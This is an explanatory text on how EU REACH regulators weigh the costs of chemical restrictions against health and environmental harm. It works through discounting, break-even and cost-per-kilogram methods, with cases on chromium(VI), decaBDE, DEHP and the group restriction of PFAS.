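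Survey values can also produce implausibly large benefits. For the siloxanes D4 and D5, which are used in shampoos, the dossier assumed that each person would pay €46 for D4 and €40 for D5 to reduce the risk to aquatic life. Across the EU this came to €19.3 billion a year, compared with costs of €42 million. People asked about one obscure chemical may well state what they would give for clean rivers in general, and they cannot give that amount again for every other chemical.

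### Discounting future harm

Companies usually pay for a restriction in its first years, while a cancer may appear decades after the exposure. Economists make the two comparable by discounting. An amount V that falls due in t years has a present value of

V / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. Most of the restriction dossiers used 4%, the European Commission's standard rate. A cancer valued at €5 million that appears in 20 years then counts as €2.3 million today. At 2% it counts as €3.4 million. Over a century the difference is much greater, with €1 million of harm worth about €20,000 at 4% and €138,000 at 2%.

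Discounting is reasonable for money, because a euro saved today can earn interest. It is harder to defend for health, since a person who gets cancer in 2056 suffers no less than one who gets it now. Regulators still discount health effects. *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population* describes discounting from the year the harm would occur back to the year of the avoided exposure. For substances that persist in the environment, a high discount rate can remove most of the harm from the calculation.

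ECHA's guidance recommends trying several discount rates if the effects extend beyond 30 years. Two of the dossiers, on bisphenol A and on cadmium in artists' paints, switched to 2% for later years. But Gabbert and Hilber found eight that neither applied a discount rate nor discussed doing so, although the substances had clear long-term effects. The totals in these eight dossiers are not comparable with those in the others.

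### Three ways to compare costs with harm

Which method an analyst can use depends on what is known.

| Method | What the analyst must know | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Costs and avoided harm, both in money | Whether the benefits exceed the costs, and by how much |
| Cost-effectiveness analysis | Costs in money, avoided harm in some other unit | The cost of each case avoided, or of each kilogram of emissions avoided |
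| Break-even analysis | Costs, and every link to the benefit except one | How large the unknown quantity must be for benefits to equal costs |

Cost-benefit analysis is the only one of the three that can show by itself whether a measure is worthwhile. Most cost-benefit analyses under REACH are partial, because some effects have no monetary value.

Cost-effectiveness analysis is useful for choosing between measures with the same aim. Suppose one measure prevents 50 cases of asthma for €5 million and a stricter one prevents 60 for €9 million. The average costs per case prevented are €100,000 and €150,000, but preventing the ten additional cases costs €400,000 each. Someone still has to decide whether preventing a case is worth that much.

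Break-even analysis is most useful when data are missing, as the restriction on lead in jewellery shows. Small children suck on jewellery and swallow lead, which lowers their IQ, but nobody knew how long they sucked on it. The dossier put the cost of the restriction at €4.6 million a year and the loss of one IQ point at €10,000 in lifetime earnings, so the restriction would have to save 460 IQ points a year to pay for itself. The analysts calculated that it would do so if children between six months and three years old had the jewellery in their mouths for an average of 32 seconds a year, with a range from 1 to 87 seconds. People who have looked after small children can judge whether that is likely, even without measurements.

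The method works less well if nobody can judge whether the threshold is plausible. For lead in PVC, the threshold was 1.24 grams of lead a year, swallowed from these products by the EU population combined. That is a tiny amount for hundreds of millions of people, but few officials would have an intuition about whether people swallow that much.

ClientEarth favours a fourth approach, multi-criteria analysis, which leaves deaths, jobs and costs in their own units and ranks the options against a list of objectives. This avoids putting a price on a death, but the decision-maker must say how much each objective matters. None of the dossiers used multi-criteria analysis.

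### A chromium plater applies for authorisation

In an invented case, a company applies to use chromium trioxide for another 12 years. Its 100 platers breathe air containing an average of 0.5 micrograms of chromium(VI) per cubic metre during their shifts. A refusal would cost society €2 million at present value.

RAC published a dose-response relationship for chromium(VI) in ECHA's *Application for authorisation* (2013), so that applicants would know in advance how it was likely to judge their estimates. It is based on workers at two American plants, in Baltimore and in Painesville, Ohio. Exposure to 12.5 micrograms per cubic metre for 40 years roughly doubled the risk of dying from lung cancer. Since the ordinary lifetime risk is about 5%, this exposure adds another 5 percentage points, and a straight line down to zero gives

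0.05 / 12.5 = 0.004 for each microgram per cubic metre

That is 4 extra deaths per 1,000 workers exposed to 1 microgram for 40 years. For the company's workforce, the expected number is

100 × 0.004 × 0.5 × (12 / 40) = 0.06 deaths

If we assume a value of €5 million per death, the expected harm is €0.3 million. Refusal costs €2 million, so the harm would have to be nearly seven times higher to reverse the result. An exposure of 3.3 micrograms, for example, or a value of €33 million per death would raise it that much.

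### Testing how far the result can be trusted

A sensitivity analysis tests whether the conclusion holds when the assumptions change. The table does this for the plating company. Its fourth row adds 10,000 neighbours who breathe 0.001 micrograms around the clock. It uses RAC's figure for the general population of 29 deaths per 1,000 people exposed to 1 microgram for 70 years.

| What changes | Expected harm (€ million) | Cost of refusal (€ million) | Cost / harm |
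|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| A death counts as €1.2 million | 0.07 | 2.0 | 28 |
| Deaths occur after 20 years, discounted at 4% | 0.14 | 2.0 | 15 |
| Neighbours are exposed too | 0.55 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Workers breathe 2 micrograms | 1.20 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Competitors gain €1.5 million | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Workers breathe 2 micrograms and competitors gain €1.5 million | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

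No single change reverses the result, but the last two errors together do. Both errors are plausible, because users of exposure models can disagree by much more than a factor of four and applicants have a strong incentive to leave out what their competitors would gain.

The dose-response figure is also uncertain. ECHA acknowledges that the straight line may overstate the risk at low exposures, because the way chromium(VI) causes cancer suggests that the risk falls faster than the dose. American analysts who used data on the Painesville workers found a risk 2.5 to 3 times lower than with the Baltimore data. The calculation covers deaths from lung cancer but omits non-fatal cases and cancers of the small intestine from larger particles that workers swallow.

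An analyst who varies one input at a time can miss combinations like the one in the last row. A probabilistic analysis, like the one Chiu and Slob used for toxicity data, would show how often the result reverses. According to Gabbert and Hilber, 20 of the 24 dossiers tested individual assumptions or scenarios, and none used a probabilistic method.

### Who gains and who loses

A total can hide who bears the risk and who benefits. In the chromium case, the company's owners, employees and customers benefit from an authorisation, while the platers bear most of the risk. Each plater has an additional 6 in 10,000 chance of dying from lung cancer, which is 60 times the lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 that ECHA gives as an indicative level for workers.

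The plating company still passes easily because it has few workers. With ten platers, the expected harm would fall to €0.03 million and the case for authorisation would look ten times stronger, although each plater would face the same risk. A regulator who looks only at the total will therefore tend to accept high individual risks at small workplaces. Reporting the individual risk next to the total would be better, and RAC could then address it directly in its advice on protective measures.

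The value of a statistical life also depends on income, because people with more money can pay more to avoid a risk. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analysts must also analyse how benefits and costs are distributed across populations. The REACH restriction dossiers mostly described these distributional effects in words, if they covered them at all.

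### How much the analysis influences restrictions

A socio-economic analysis (SEA) is only useful if it can change the decision. Gabbert and Hilber conclude that authorities chose their preferred option largely independently of the analysis's results. For D4 and D5, the authority chose an option costing €42 million a year over one with the same estimated benefit costing €25 million a year. It did so because the more expensive option's cost per kilogram was in line with that of earlier restrictions.

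The Commission's final decisions did not always follow the estimated costs and benefits either. It restricted bisphenol A in till receipts although the estimated costs were €22.3 million a year and the benefits €4.3 million. It rejected the proposed restriction on cadmium in artists' paints although the dossier estimated benefits of €1.3 million and costs of €0.3 million. In that case, however, RAC and SEAC had not accepted that the benefits were larger than the costs.

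In the 13 dossiers with figures for both costs and benefits, restrictions with higher costs also had higher benefits. Gabbert and Hilber interpret this as a sign that authorities accept higher costs when they expect greater benefits. It could equally be an effect of scale, since a restriction that covers more products will usually cost more and prevent more harm.

### The charge that companies count their own losses as society's

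For authorisations, the most common criticism is that the applicant writes the analysis. ClientEarth cites a 2018 review by Georgiou, Rheinberger and Vainio, who were former SEAC members and ECHA staff. The review covered more than 100 applications and found that most applicants considered the effects on their own company and ignored the wider economy. ClientEarth says this has continued. When the company Viega applied to use chromium trioxide for etching plastics, it described its own losses in detail but left the section on other effects on society empty.

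*Lost at SEA*, by ChemSec, a Swedish organisation that campaigns for safer chemicals, reports that ECHA's review of the first 100 opinions found that applicants had overestimated the benefits in 75% of cases. Most of the excess came from estimates of lost jobs and profits. A book chapter, *The status of socio-economic analysis in the authorisation and restriction dossiers* (2023), adds that almost all applications succeeded although SEAC had identified major flaws in them. SEAC can use only what the applicant and third parties submit, and competitors with a safer product rarely take part.

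The 75% suggests that SEAC and ECHA do notice the exaggeration. Even so, correcting it may not matter. ClientEarth mentions an application by the tap manufacturer Grohe, which ECHA presented as a good example. Grohe valued the cancer risk of one use at €7,099 and put the cost of closing and relocating its plant at €183 million. Even if 99% of that cost were somebody else's gain, the remaining €1.8 million would be more than 250 times the estimated harm.

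That argument supports the result but not the analysis. If almost any plausible loss outweighs the risk to a small workforce, the comparison screens out very few applications, and the decision depends on whether a suitable alternative exists. ClientEarth draws a similar conclusion and wants the Commission to stop relying on SEAs in their current form. It proposes assessing effects on society as part of the analysis of alternatives, including whether the use is critical to health, safety or the functioning of society. This is close to an essential-use test.

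As long as Article 60 requires benefits to outweigh the risk, though, somebody has to estimate both. A more modest reform would make applicants subtract what competitors would gain and state how much higher the harm would have to be to reverse the result. In the chromium case, the first change would reduce the margin from 6.7 to 1.7, and SEAC would know to look closely at the exposure data.

### The charge that what cannot be quantified drops out

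For restrictions, the main criticism is that costs are easier to calculate than benefits. *Restricted Success* (Buonsante, De Pous and colleagues, 2017), a report for the European Environmental Bureau network of environmental organisations, argues that RAC and SEAC produce precise figures for the familiar part of a problem and neglect the rest. Its two main examples are PFOA and bisphenol A.

In 2014 Germany and Norway proposed banning PFOA at concentrations above 2 parts per billion. Manufacturers objected that the substitutes themselves contain traces of PFOA. The committees then proposed limits of 25 parts per billion for PFOA and its salts and 1,000 for related substances, along with exemptions, some lasting up to 20 years. Buonsante and colleagues complain that the committees did not estimate how these changes would affect health or the environment.

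The manufacturers' argument was reasonable, because a limit that the substitutes cannot meet would obstruct the switch away from PFOA, but it is not enough to justify a limit 500 times the original. The example also fits the general criticism poorly, because the committees' mistake here was to calculate too little.

For bisphenol A, RAC modelled in detail how much of the substance passes through the skin of people who handle till receipts. It left out what they swallow when they touch their mouths because there were no data, even though the risk characterisation ratio was already close to 1. RAC also set a DNEL 50 times higher than the one France had proposed, after rejecting studies that found effects at very low doses. SEAC judged the restriction unlikely to be proportionate, although it had estimated the cost at only 20 to 60 eurocents a year per working EU citizen.

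In Gabbert and Hilber's figures for bisphenol A, the benefits would have to be about five times higher to equal the costs. That is a small margin for an estimate that omits one route of exposure and depends on a disputed DNEL. The benefits also included only avoided treatment costs, not the suffering of women with breast cancer. Survey values like the OECD's would include suffering, at least for the illnesses that the surveys cover.

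Buonsante and colleagues go further and object to any rule requiring benefits to exceed costs. They are right that Article 68 contains no such rule. Their claim that monetary estimates always understate the benefits is less convincing, because it is hard to reconcile with the €19.3 billion estimate for D4 and D5.

A regulatory decision implies a monetary value for health even if nobody calculates one. When the Commission restricted bisphenol A at an estimated cost of €22.3 million a year, it in effect judged the avoided illness, and whatever else it took into account, to be worth at least that much. Some critics would stop valuing health in money altogether. Food Packaging Forum reports that the charity CHEM Trust called for replacing the most hazardous groups of chemicals instead of continuing with "complex and misleading attempts to monetize health and environmental impacts". But officials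 and the public can more easily dispute the value a decision implies if the opinion states it, along with the effects that nobody could quantify and the result under each of the competing DNELs.

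## Deciding when no dose-response relationship can be derived

Some chemicals build up in living things and hardly break down, so toxicologists cannot set a concentration that will stay safe. Regulators call them PBT (persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic) or vPvB (very persistent and very bioaccumulative) substances. RAC cannot calculate a meaningful risk characterisation ratio (RCR) for them, and SEAC has no estimate of avoided illnesses to value. The committees instead compare how many kilograms of the substance each option would keep out of the environment, and the cost per kilogram avoided.

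### Why the ratio fails for persistent substances

An environmental RCR is meaningful only if the predicted concentration levels off. When factories release E tonnes of a substance a year and it breaks down at a constant rate k, the amount in the environment after t years is

stock = (E / k) × (1 − e^(−kt)), where k = ln 2 / half-life

The table shows the stock in tonnes for an invented emission of 100 tonnes a year.

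| Half-life | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years | 10 years after a ban in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 144 | 144 | 144 | 0.1 |
| 100 years | 970 | 2,710 | 7,210 | 2,530 |
| No breakdown | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |

If the half-life is one year, the stock levels off within a few years and disappears soon after emissions stop, whereas with a half-life of 100 years it keeps growing for centuries. If the PNEC corresponds to a stock of 2,000 tonnes, the RCR for the longer-lived substance is 0.5 after ten years, which counts as adequate control, and 1.4 after thirty. If an authority bans the substance at that point, the ratio will stay above 1 for another 44 years.

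The PNEC is also doubtful, because a laboratory test on fish lasts weeks or months, while a persistent chemical can move up the food chain for decades and reach species that nobody has tested. In ECHA's *Opinion on an Annex XV dossier proposing restrictions on DecaBDE* (2015), RAC accepted that such substances can have effects that are unpredictable in the long term and hard to reverse, even after emissions stop. It therefore agreed to do without a PNEC and an RCR, and to treat emissions as a proxy for risk.

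Emissions can serve as a proxy for harm because each kilogram emitted adds to a stock in the environment that shrinks very slowly. A measure that prevents more emissions should therefore also prevent more harm, however steep the unknown dose-response relationship is. An authority can use this proxy to rank the options for a single substance, but not to estimate how much harm each option would prevent.

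### The cost of a kilogram of decaBDE

DecaBDE is a flame retardant used in plastics and textiles. ECHA estimated that 4.74 tonnes of it escaped in the EU in 2014, of which 4.15 tonnes came from products in use and the rest from production and waste. This was the midpoint between a low estimate of 2.17 tonnes and a worst case of 7.32. As a check, ECHA also calculated releases to water from the amounts of decaBDE that others had measured in sewage sludge. The result was 2.76 tonnes a year, reasonably close to the 2.32 tonnes it had predicted.

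The restriction dossier put the cost of a ban at about €2.2 million a year, so

€2,200,000 / 4,740 kg = about €464 per kilogram avoided

At the same total cost, the low emission estimate gives about €1,000 per kilogram and the high estimate gives about €300. This range is modest compared with the uncertainty in most toxicological estimates, but it covers only the uncertainty in the emissions.

It is harder to establish how much harmful product a kilogram of decaBDE forms. ECHA's Member State Committee, which identifies substances of very high concern, could not conclude that decaBDE itself was a PBT substance. It listed decaBDE because the molecule probably loses bromine atoms in the environment and turns into smaller molecules that are PBT substances. The dossier suggested that between 0.1% and 10% of decaBDE in soil and sediment breaks down this way each year. After ten years, about 65%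 of a kilogram would have changed at the higher rate and about 1% at the lower rate. The cost per kilogram of harmful product formed in that time would be roughly €700 at the higher rate and €47,000 at the lower rate.

RAC acknowledged that a kilogram of decaBDE is not equivalent to a kilogram of PBT substance. But because conversion is slow, decaBDE already in the soil will continue to produce the smaller molecules for a very long time. RAC could not quantify this and, having no better proxy, kept using decaBDE emissions.

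RAC also considered harm to the developing brain. Most academic studies in rodents found such an effect, but a study that followed the official test guideline did not. The guideline study reported a no-effect dose of 1,000 mg/kg a day, whereas Health Canada judged it to be 10 mg/kg a day. RAC concluded that decaBDE can cause or contribute to this harm. Because the dossier contained no suitable exposure data, RAC could not estimate how many children were at risk, and SEAC had to assess the effect qualitatively.

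The cost per kilogram also does not account for whatever replaces the substance. Of the thirteen alternatives to decaBDE listed in the dossier, the most practical was EBP, another brominated flame retardant, which may itself turn into PBT substances. If manufacturers switched to EBP and it proved as harmful, the cost per kilogram of decaBDE avoided would still be €464, but the environment would be no better off. RAC noted this concern but supported the ban, with exemptions for aircraft and for electrical equipment that another law already covered.

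### What earlier decisions can and cannot justify

An official cannot tell from the €464 figure whether the ban is worth its cost. That would require a value for keeping one kilogram of decaBDE out of the environment, and nobody has one because the dose-response relationship is missing.

SEAC gets round this by comparing the figure with the cost per kilogram of earlier restrictions. Two mercury restrictions had cost about €650 per kilogram for phenylmercury compounds and about €4,100 for measuring devices, so decaBDE looked inexpensive at €464. The Commission restricted decaBDE in 2017, and its cost per kilogram also became a benchmark. The authority in the siloxane case relied on the same kind of comparison.

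In 2015 the economists Frans Oosterhuis and Roy Brouwer reviewed past decisions on persistent substances and found that authorities rarely rejected a measure as too expensive if it cost less than €1,000 per kilogram, and would probably reject one that cost more than €50,000. Past decisions give little guidance between those values. The measure for decaBDE costs less than €1,000 per kilogram, but the figure could be close to €50,000 if one counts only the harmful molecules that form within ten years.

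Benchmarks of this kind make decisions more consistent, and a company can reasonably object if an authority demands €20,000 per kilogram from it and €500 from everyone else. But they are weak evidence that a measure is worthwhile. If the early restrictions were too strict or too lenient, later ones that follow them will be too. A kilogram is also a poor unit for comparing substances, because a kilogram of mercury and a kilogram of flame retardant do different kinds of damage.

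### Chlorinated paraffins and the cost of the last kilogram

Cost per kilogram is more useful for choosing between versions of the same restriction. For example, ECHA proposed two ways of restricting medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which are oily liquids used in PVC and in fluids for cutting and shaping metal. Option A would ban their manufacture, sale and use in concentrations of 0.1% or more after two years. Option B would not ban manufacture and would exempt oil-based metalworking fluids for seven years.

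In ECHA's *Opinion on an Annex XV dossier proposing restrictions on Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins* (2023), RAC supported option A, which it judged most appropriate for reducing the risk, and opposed the derogation. SEAC preferred option B after taking costs and benefits into account. RAC added that if the Commission granted the derogation, the ban on manufacture should start only after the derogation ended.

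Both committees can be right by their own standards. Suppose, for example, that a full ban would avoid 10,000 kilograms of emissions over 20 years and cost €30 million, while a ban with a derogation would avoid 8,000 kilograms and cost €6 million.

| Option | Emissions avoided (kg) | Cost (€ million) | Average cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with derogation | 8,000 | 6 | €750 |
| Full ban | 10,000 | 30 | €3,000 |
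| Extra effect of the full ban | 2,000 | 24 | €12,000 |

RAC would choose the full ban because it avoids more emissions. SEAC would notice that avoiding the last 2,000 kilograms costs €12,000 per kilogram, sixteen times the average for the rest. Whether that is too much remains a political judgement, because past decisions give little guidance on costs in this range.

The committees agreed that the restriction should extend to related molecules that are very persistent, although ECHA had not identified them as PBT or vPvB substances. This point later became important for PFAS.

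### When experts dispute whether a threshold exists: DEHP

For other substances, the difficulty is biological. The body clears the plastic softener DEHP within days, so it does not accumulate as decaBDE does. But it lowers testosterone in male rat foetuses during the short period when their reproductive organs form, and toxicologists disagree about whether there is a dose below which DEHP does no such harm.

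The argument for a threshold is that the body regulates its hormones and can tolerate a small fall in their levels. The argument against it is that a foetus has little capacity to compensate, and that some foetuses already have low testosterone or are exposed to other chemicals with the same effect. For them, even a small additional dose may matter. Animal tests are unlikely to settle the question, because if a dose harms one litter in 100, a group of 20 litters has an 82% chance of showing no harm.

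RAC has treated DEHP as having a threshold. Its reference DNEL for the general population is 0.048 mg/kg a day, before adjusting for how much of a dose the body absorbs. An exposure of 0.04 mg/kg a day would have an RCR of 0.8 and pass. If DEHP has no threshold, the same exposure may harm some children, and halving it would help.

RAC dealt with part of this concern by adding up the RCRs of DEHP and three related phthalates. In 2012 RAC did not support a Danish proposal to restrict the four in consumer products, because it thought the data did not show a risk from combined exposure. When ECHA and Denmark proposed a restriction again with newer data, RAC kept the threshold but agreed in 2017 that there was a risk. The Commission adopted a restriction the following year.

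The dispute matters most for authorisation, because a company can use the adequate-control route only if a threshold can be determined. This wording makes the regulators' task easier, since they have to decide only whether the available evidence is enough to determine a threshold, not whether one exists. But if RAC wrongly accepts a threshold, some harm continues with official approval. If it wrongly rejects one, companies must either pay for exposure reductions that help nobody or show that the benefits of a use outweigh a risk that does not exist.

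### The proposal to restrict all PFAS

The restriction of PFAS applies the emissions approach on a far larger scale. A PFAS molecule contains at least one carbon atom that is bonded to two or three fluorine atoms and to no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. The carbon-fluorine bond is very strong, which makes PFAS useful in waterproof jackets, non-stick pans, medical devices and semiconductor production, but also means that they, or the substances they turn into, hardly break down.

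In January 2023, authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed banning the manufacture, sale and use of more than 10,000 PFAS as a group, with some exemptions. They had announced the plan in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Assessing each substance separately was hardly possible. According to onvista's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026), the European Court of Auditors found that companies have not registered most of these substances, which leaves the EU with little information on their hazards.

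Grouping also prevents companies from replacing one PFAS with another that turns out to be as bad. Manufacturers had already replaced PFOA with GenX, for example.

de la Flor Tejero (2026), in *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, a presentation by an ECHA official, describes what happened next. The first consultation brought more than 5,600 comments. In June 2025 the five authorities published a revised proposal, which covered eight sectors in addition to manufacturing and the original 14 sectors. RAC and SEAC took the new material into account but did not evaluate the eight sectors in detail. RAC adopted its opinion on 2 March 2026, and SEAC agreed a draft eight days later. A second consultation, on SEAC's draft, brought another 3,511 comments from 44 countries.

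### What RAC concluded

RAC treated all PFAS in the proposal as non-threshold substances because they accumulate in the environment. Removing PFAS from soil and groundwater is extremely difficult and expensive, if it is possible at all, so concentrations rise as long as emissions continue. Many PFAS also have other harmful properties, which vary across the group. "Non-threshold" here does not mean that a single molecule can cause disease, as toxicologists assume for substances that damage DNA. In fact, the European Food Safety Authority has set a tolerable weekly intake of 4.4 nanograms per kilogram of body weight for four well-studied PFAS.

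*Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, gives RAC's emission estimates for the next 30 years. The last column is derived from the other figures.

| Option | Reduction in emissions | Emissions avoided (million tonnes) | Emissions that remain (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban after 18 months | 96% | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Ban with the derogations that the five authorities proposed | 76% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

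A 76% reduction leaves six times the emissions that a 96% reduction does. RAC therefore preferred a nearly complete ban. It accepted some general exemptions in principle, but of the many derogations for particular uses, it supported only the 13.5-year ones for protective equipment, such as firefighters' clothing. These would add about 5,900 tonnes, or less than 0.2% of the emissions expected without a ban.

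The 96% figure is slightly too high because it leaves out some emissions from spare parts, second-hand goods, recycled materials and PFAS used as active substances in pesticides and medicines.

If the Commission allows more derogations, RAC wants it to require companies to label products, draw up a PFAS management plan for each industrial site and, in many cases, monitor and report emissions. RAC could not identify suitable emission limits for PFAS factories from the information it had.

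### How SEAC dealt with missing data

SEAC's final opinion, adopted on 19 November 2026, supports a ban on PFAS as a group, with derogations for uses where the costs to society of a ban would exceed the benefits. ECHA had said in March that both committees "support an EU-wide restriction, subject to specific derogations", as quoted in National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026). That summary is accurate but does not show how few derogations RAC was willing to support.

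The five authorities had proposed derogations mainly where no feasible alternative existed. In its draft opinion, SEAC considered this criterion too narrow and wanted to compare the emissions from each use with the cost of giving it up. It found a derogation justified or likely to be justified for most medical devices, hard chrome plating and several uses in electronics. It rejected one for CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Most derogations would last five or twelve years after the general 18-month transition period, durations that SEAC called rather arbitrary.

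For many other uses, the data did not allow this comparison. The table shows how SEAC responded.

| Gap in the evidence | SEAC's response | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No detailed assessment of eight sectors | A time-limited derogation for every use in them until somebody has evaluated them | Draft and final |
| Uses that nobody has identified or described well enough | A warning that further derogations may be necessary, without saying which | Draft and final |
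| Costs and benefits of RAC's additional controls | Support in principle, but no conclusion on whether they are proportionate | Draft and final |
| Effects of banning active substances in pesticides, biocides and medicines | No support for a derogation without a time limit | Draft |
| Time that recyclers of plastic, paper and textiles need | A time-limited derogation of unspecified length | Draft |
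| Cost of replacing PFAS strings on professional musicians' instruments | A derogation "could be justified", depending on the cultural value that politicians attach to them | Draft |

The eight sectors cover printing, seals, machinery, explosives, military equipment, technical textiles, medical uses outside the original assessment, and a broad industrial category that includes solvents and catalysts. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), a law firm's account of the final opinion, says the temporary derogation would apply until proportionality can be decided. SEAC considered the derogations it found justified to be necessary but not sufficient, and it could not specify the others needed because of data gaps and the breadth of the proposal.

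This answer leaves the Commission in a difficult position. It has to write a list of exemptions, but its own advisers have told it that the list is probably incomplete and that they do not know what is missing. A seal in a chemical plant or a part in a medical scanner may contain a PFAS that the operator has never heard of. If the list omits such uses, the ban could stop valuable ones for which nobody thought to request an exemption.

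The temporary derogation protects against that mistake in the eight sectors, but it allows continued emissions from uses that may have good alternatives. It also weakens the incentive to supply data, because a company whose use would fail a proper evaluation benefits until the evaluation is finished. An applicant for authorisation can benefit from a slow decision in a similar way. The arrangement would be more convincing if it ended on a fixed date, whether or not the evaluation was complete.

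ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026), which quotes ECHA's announcement, confirms that in November SEAC still lacked the information to assess the costs and benefits of RAC's controls. RAC was relying on these controls to limit the damage from derogations that it mostly opposed.

The benchmarks from earlier restrictions help little here. The proposed derogations would add about 700,000 tonnes of emissions over 30 years. At €1,000 per kilogram, a level that authorities have rarely rejected, avoiding those emissions would justify a cost of €700 billion. Few people would accept that figure without knowing which PFAS would be emitted. A benchmark that seemed reasonable for five tonnes of flame retardant a year does not transfer to a group of 10,000 substances that includes refrigerant gases.

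### Industry's objection: no risk shown for each substance

Many companies object that the ban covers substances for which nobody has shown a risk. Their best example is fluoropolymers, the solid plastics in non-stick coatings, cables and seals. RAC acknowledged that there is limited evidence that they move through the environment, accumulate in living things or are toxic. It still included them because factories making them and waste containing them release other PFAS, and because the plastics can break up into tiny particles. SEAC's draft also refused to exclude them.

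RAC treated fluorinated gases similarly. It recognised that they generally have low toxicity, but they are very persistent and mobile, contribute to global warming and account for a large share of PFAS emissions. RAC even rejected an exclusion that the five authorities had proposed for certain PFAS they considered fully degradable, because it found the evidence insufficient.

The objection is right that nobody has shown that every PFAS makes people ill, and nobody will soon, because most PFAS are unregistered. But requiring such proof would make regulation nearly impossible. Even if authorities assessed 100 PFAS a year, far more than they manage now, they would need a century, and most of the PFAS that companies released in the meantime would still be in the environment.

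The companies have a stronger case against using tonnage as a measure of harm. When RAC adds up emissions, a tonne of refrigerant gas counts as much as a tonne of PFOA, which is toxic and accumulates in people. Because gases make up much of the total, the 96% figure could be very similar whether or not the ban dealt with the most toxic PFAS. Separate emissions estimates for each subgroup would let the Commission see what each derogation adds. The weakness of tonnage as a measure is a reason to be careful with the total, and perhaps to treat some gases differently, but it does not show that fluoropolymers are harmless over their whole life cycle.

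Some companies argue about the consequences of regulation rather than the risk. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the European pharmaceutical industry federation warned that firms would move production abroad unless medicines get clear and lasting derogations. But in its draft, SEAC found no case for an unlimited derogation for active substances when nobody had assessed the effects of banning them.

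### Environmental groups' objection: derogations prolong emissions

Environmental organisations accept the group approach but fear that the derogations will undermine it. The European Environmental Bureau's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) calls for few and strictly time-limited derogations, and for policymakers to resolve the remaining uncertainties through the precautionary principle. After the final opinion, the Bureau's Amelie Ott said that derogations should cover only essential uses with no alternative.

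RAC's figures support the concern, because the proposed derogations would leave emissions six times higher than under a full ban. Time limits help less than they would for an ordinary pollutant, because the PFAS released during a 13.5-year derogation stay in the environment after the use stops.

Seven EU member states and Norway make the argument on economic grounds, citing a Commission report that found stopping PFAS releases at source would save €110 billion by 2040, while treating polluted water would cost more than €1,000 billion. These figures are a good reason to act early on PFAS in general, but they do not show whether a derogation for a particular seal or medical device is worthwhile. That depends on how much that use emits and what happens without it.

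SEAC answers that some bans would do more harm than the emissions they prevent. That is plausible for a medical device without a substitute, but much less so for a use that received its derogation only because nobody had examined it. Ott's test would distinguish between these two cases, whereas SEAC's interim derogation covers every use in the eight sectors, essential or not.

The Commission must now draft the restriction. It has already promised to ban PFAS in everyday consumer products such as clothing and pizza boxes, with exceptions for sectors it considers essential, including health and defence.

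## Deciding now, deciding with conditions, or asking for more data

SEAC could not evaluate eight sectors of the PFAS proposal, so it recommended that PFAS uses in those sectors continue until they are evaluated. A regulator with incomplete evidence can restrict a substance, permit it, permit it with conditions or for a limited time, or require a test before deciding. The best choice depends on how serious each possible mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether better data would arrive in time to be useful.

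### Two kinds of error

Regulators make a false negative error when they permit a substance that turns out to do serious harm, and a false positive error when they restrict one that turns out to do little. The two errors rarely cost the same. Take an invented substance that will cause €40 million of harm if toxicologists' suspicions are right and €2 million if they are wrong. A restriction would prevent the harm and cost €10 million. A false negative then costs €30 million more than the right decision (40 − 10), and a false positive costs €8 million more (10 − 2). If p is the probability that the suspicions are right, the regulator should restrict when

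p × 30 > (1 − p) × 8, which means p > 0.21

A restriction can be the better choice even when the suspicions are probably wrong. If the serious harm were €400 million instead of €40 million, a 2% chance of it would be enough to justify restriction.

A wrong decision does less harm if the authority can reverse it. An authority can lift an unnecessary restriction, although companies do not recover what they spent on new equipment. It can also withdraw a permission, and exposure then ends soon if the substance breaks down within weeks but continues for decades if the substance is persistent. HEAL (2025), a campaign group, cites estimates that cleaning up PFAS over the next 20 years would cost €95 billion if emissions stopped immediately and €2 trillion if they continued. The second figure also covers newer PFAS, so delay accounts for only part of the difference.

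| Choice | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | The harm could be large or permanent, and substitutes exist | A useful product disappears for little gain |
| Permit | Even pessimistic assumptions imply little harm | Nobody looks at the substance again |
| Permit with conditions | Known measures reduce exposure, and inspectors can check them | Companies comply only on paper |
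| Permit for a limited time | A substitute or better data will soon be available | Renewal becomes routine |
| Require a test first | The result could change the decision and will come soon | Harm continues during the test, or people go without a useful product |

### What a test is worth

Suppose toxicologists put the probability of serious harm from the invented substance at 0.2. The expected harm without a restriction, in millions of euros, is

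0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6

This is slightly less than the €10 million cost of a restriction, so a regulator who had to decide today would permit the substance. A regulator who knew the truth would restrict it in the first case, at a cost of €10 million, and permit it in the second, with €2 million of harm. Before the truth is known, the expected cost of deciding this way is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

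Knowing the test result before deciding is therefore worth at most 9.6 − 3.6 = €6 million, which economists call the expected value of perfect information. In four cases out of five, the test doesn't change the regulator's decision. All of its value comes from the fifth case, when it prevents a €30 million mistake.

The value changes with the probability of serious harm, as the table shows in millions of euros.

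| Probability of serious harm | Expected harm if permitted | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.8 | Permit | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | Permit | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | Restrict | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 36.2 | Restrict | 0.8 |

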